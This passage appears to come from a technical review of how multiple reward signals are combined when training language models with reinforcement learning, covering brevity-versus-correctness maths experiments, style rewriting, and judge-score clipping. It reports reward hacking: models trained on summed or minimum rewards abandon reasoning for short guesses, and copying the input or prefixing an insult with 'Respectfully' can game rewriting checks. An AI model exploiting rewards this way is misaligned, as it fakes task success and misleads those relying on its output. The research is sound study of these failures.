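| Sum of standardised scores | 15.1 | 13.7 | 21.7 | 20.2 |
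| Minimum | 14.2 | 12.5 | 21.9 | 20.5 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 45.3 | 16.4 | 58.1 | 33.2 |

Under the sums and the minimum, the models stopped reasoning and wrote bare guesses, usually about nine tokens long. Li and colleagues explain the failure of the equal sum with a simplified model of two strategies. The easy strategy always earns the brevity reward, while the hard one aims for a correct answer and sometimes misses. The easy strategy's expected lead is

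$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,[f(1,0)-f(0,0)]$$

where $\eta$ is the chance that a response earns both rewards, $\rho$ is the chance that the hard strategy otherwise gets the answer right, and $f(1,0)$ is the combined reward for earning just one of the two. They prove that if $f(1,0)$ is greater than $f(0,0)$ and neither chance is 1, an idealised version of GRPO ends up using the easy strategy from any starting point.

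The minimum is zero when an answer earns only one reward, so the proof doesn't cover it. Training with the minimum probably failed because guesses are sometimes right. The smaller model's guesses were correct about one time in eight and earned the full reward, while a long correct solution earned nothing. Guessing was a big improvement on the untrained model's 0.6%, but the model trained to put correctness first produced more answers that were both correct and short than the model rewarded only for such answers.

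That successful reward gives 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a correct but long one and 1 for a correct short one, so the model can learn to solve problems first and shorten its solutions later.

In a second test, Li and colleagues replaced brevity with a deliberately flawed reward for negative answers, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The smaller model solved 38.7% of problems when trained with the minimum and 4.0% with the sum weighted 0.9 to 0.1. The larger model solved 5.1% with the minimum and 61.6% with the sum.

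For rewriting, the closest parallel to the easy strategy is copying the input. A copy always passes on content and fluency but almost never on style, so it scores about 0.67 if the reward is the share of checks passed. A real attempt that passes each check with probability 0.6 scores only 0.60 on average, so training would favour the copy. Under an all-pass reward, the copy scores about 0 and the attempt averages 0.22 if the checks are independent. Non-compensating rules can therefore protect against copying, although they did not protect against guessing. They would still be vulnerable to a trick that sometimes passes every check, such as putting "Respectfully" in front of an insult.

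The layered reward is harder to apply to rewriting, which has no single requirement that clearly comes first. Li and colleagues choose the main reward by training briefly on each one alone and picking the one that changes the model least. For rewriting, that could well be content, since many models can already copy the input. Copies would then earn partial credit. Li and colleagues leave tasks with several main requirements to future work.

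### Unequal gains across criteria

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) examines rewards that average a judge model's scores on many criteria. It defines a criterion's gain as the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. If style scores average 0.90 for responses that meet the style requirement and 0.10 for those that don't, the style gain is 0.80. If the corresponding content scores are 0.85 and 0.65, the content gain is 0.20. With equal weights, meeting the style requirement then adds four times as much to the reward as meeting the content requirement.

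Fan and colleagues found that dividing each score by its gain made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, even though they used the true labels to calculate the gains. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the errors in that score. In the example, it would multiply the content errors by 5 and the style errors by only 1.25. Stretching a content score that runs from 0.6 to 1 can magnify its errors in the same way.

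Fan and colleagues instead limit extreme scores. They split all the scores in a group into a low cluster and a high cluster, find the median of each, and move any score outside the range between the two medians to the nearer median. They then average the scores as before. They trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts, using three random seeds for each reward, and tested it on WritingBench, which scores responses from 10 to 100. The untrained model scored 43.3. Training on the average of the raw scores raised this to 45.8, and limiting the scores before averaging raised it to 52.2. Both rewards were averages, so the 6.4-point difference came from limiting the scores.

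Even when the scores are limited to an interval, a high score can still offset a low one in a sum. For the four civil rewrites, the interval runs from 0.20 to 0.90. Applying it lowers the compliment's advantage from +0.09 to −0.29, level with the copy's, but the attempt with broken grammar stays last at −1.06. Fan and colleagues also count a ranking as correct when responses that meet more criteria come first. By that standard, the copy, the compliment and the attempt with broken grammar are equally good, since each meets two of the three requirements. Better rankings by that standard, or a higher WritingBench score, don't necessarily mean more balanced edits.

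### Other explanations for balance

None of these rewriting experiments changed only the rule, from a sum to a product or an all-pass reward, so they don't show whether non-compensating rules cause more balanced edits. The best evidence for this effect comes from instruction following, where He and colleagues got better results from an all-pass reward than from the share of criteria met. But meaning similarity fell under STAMP's plain product, and the minimum failed on the maths problems.

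A good starting model may matter more than the rule for combining scores. Before any preference training, STAMP's fine-tuned model had an average product of 0.657 on the formality task. STEER, which Liu and May retrained on the same base model, finished at 0.686. Hallinan and colleagues also began with 2.2 million examples, because a general paraphraser rarely writes in the target style and would have given reinforcement learning few outputs in that style to learn from.

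Even a reward for style alone did not always reduce meaning similarity much. Liu and May tested ASTRAPOP, which further trains an existing paraphrasing system for style strength. On the 11 styles, its style score rose from 0.38 to 0.54, while meaning similarity fell only from 0.63 to 0.60. But those averages include some very unbalanced edits. When given the lyric "I'm not sorry that it's over" to rewrite in Shakespeare's style, ASTRAPOP returned the opening lines of *Richard III*, while STAMP wrote "I am not sorry That 'tis o'er."

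The choice of training pairs also affects balance. When Liu and May generated two rewrites per source instead of ten, STAMP's meaning similarity fell from 0.80 to 0.69, while style stayed the same and fluency rose slightly. When they kept ten rewrites but picked the losing rewrite in each pair at random, meaning similarity rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and style fell from 0.75 to 0.64. They set the exponents by the same procedure in every case.

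STAMP's exponents may have helped by correcting the scale of the scores. Similarity scores often vary within a narrow range, and an exponent stretches the differences. When Liu and May selected examples for the first stage of training, they raised meaning similarity to the power of 8, which makes the value for a score of 0.90 about 2.6 times as large as the value for 0.80. A larger content weight in a sum might have had a similar effect.

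Keeping the signals separate can also produce balanced edits. STEER's three labels improved every score without changing the combining rule, and the Pareto comparisons that Yamashita and colleagues use avoid deciding how much gain on one check makes up for a loss on another. The single-score experiments in *AuthorMix* and the single-check versions that Ziegenbein and colleagues trained support a more basic explanation, that models tend to neglect whatever the reward leaves out. A well-weighted sum of style, content and fluency scores would also address this.
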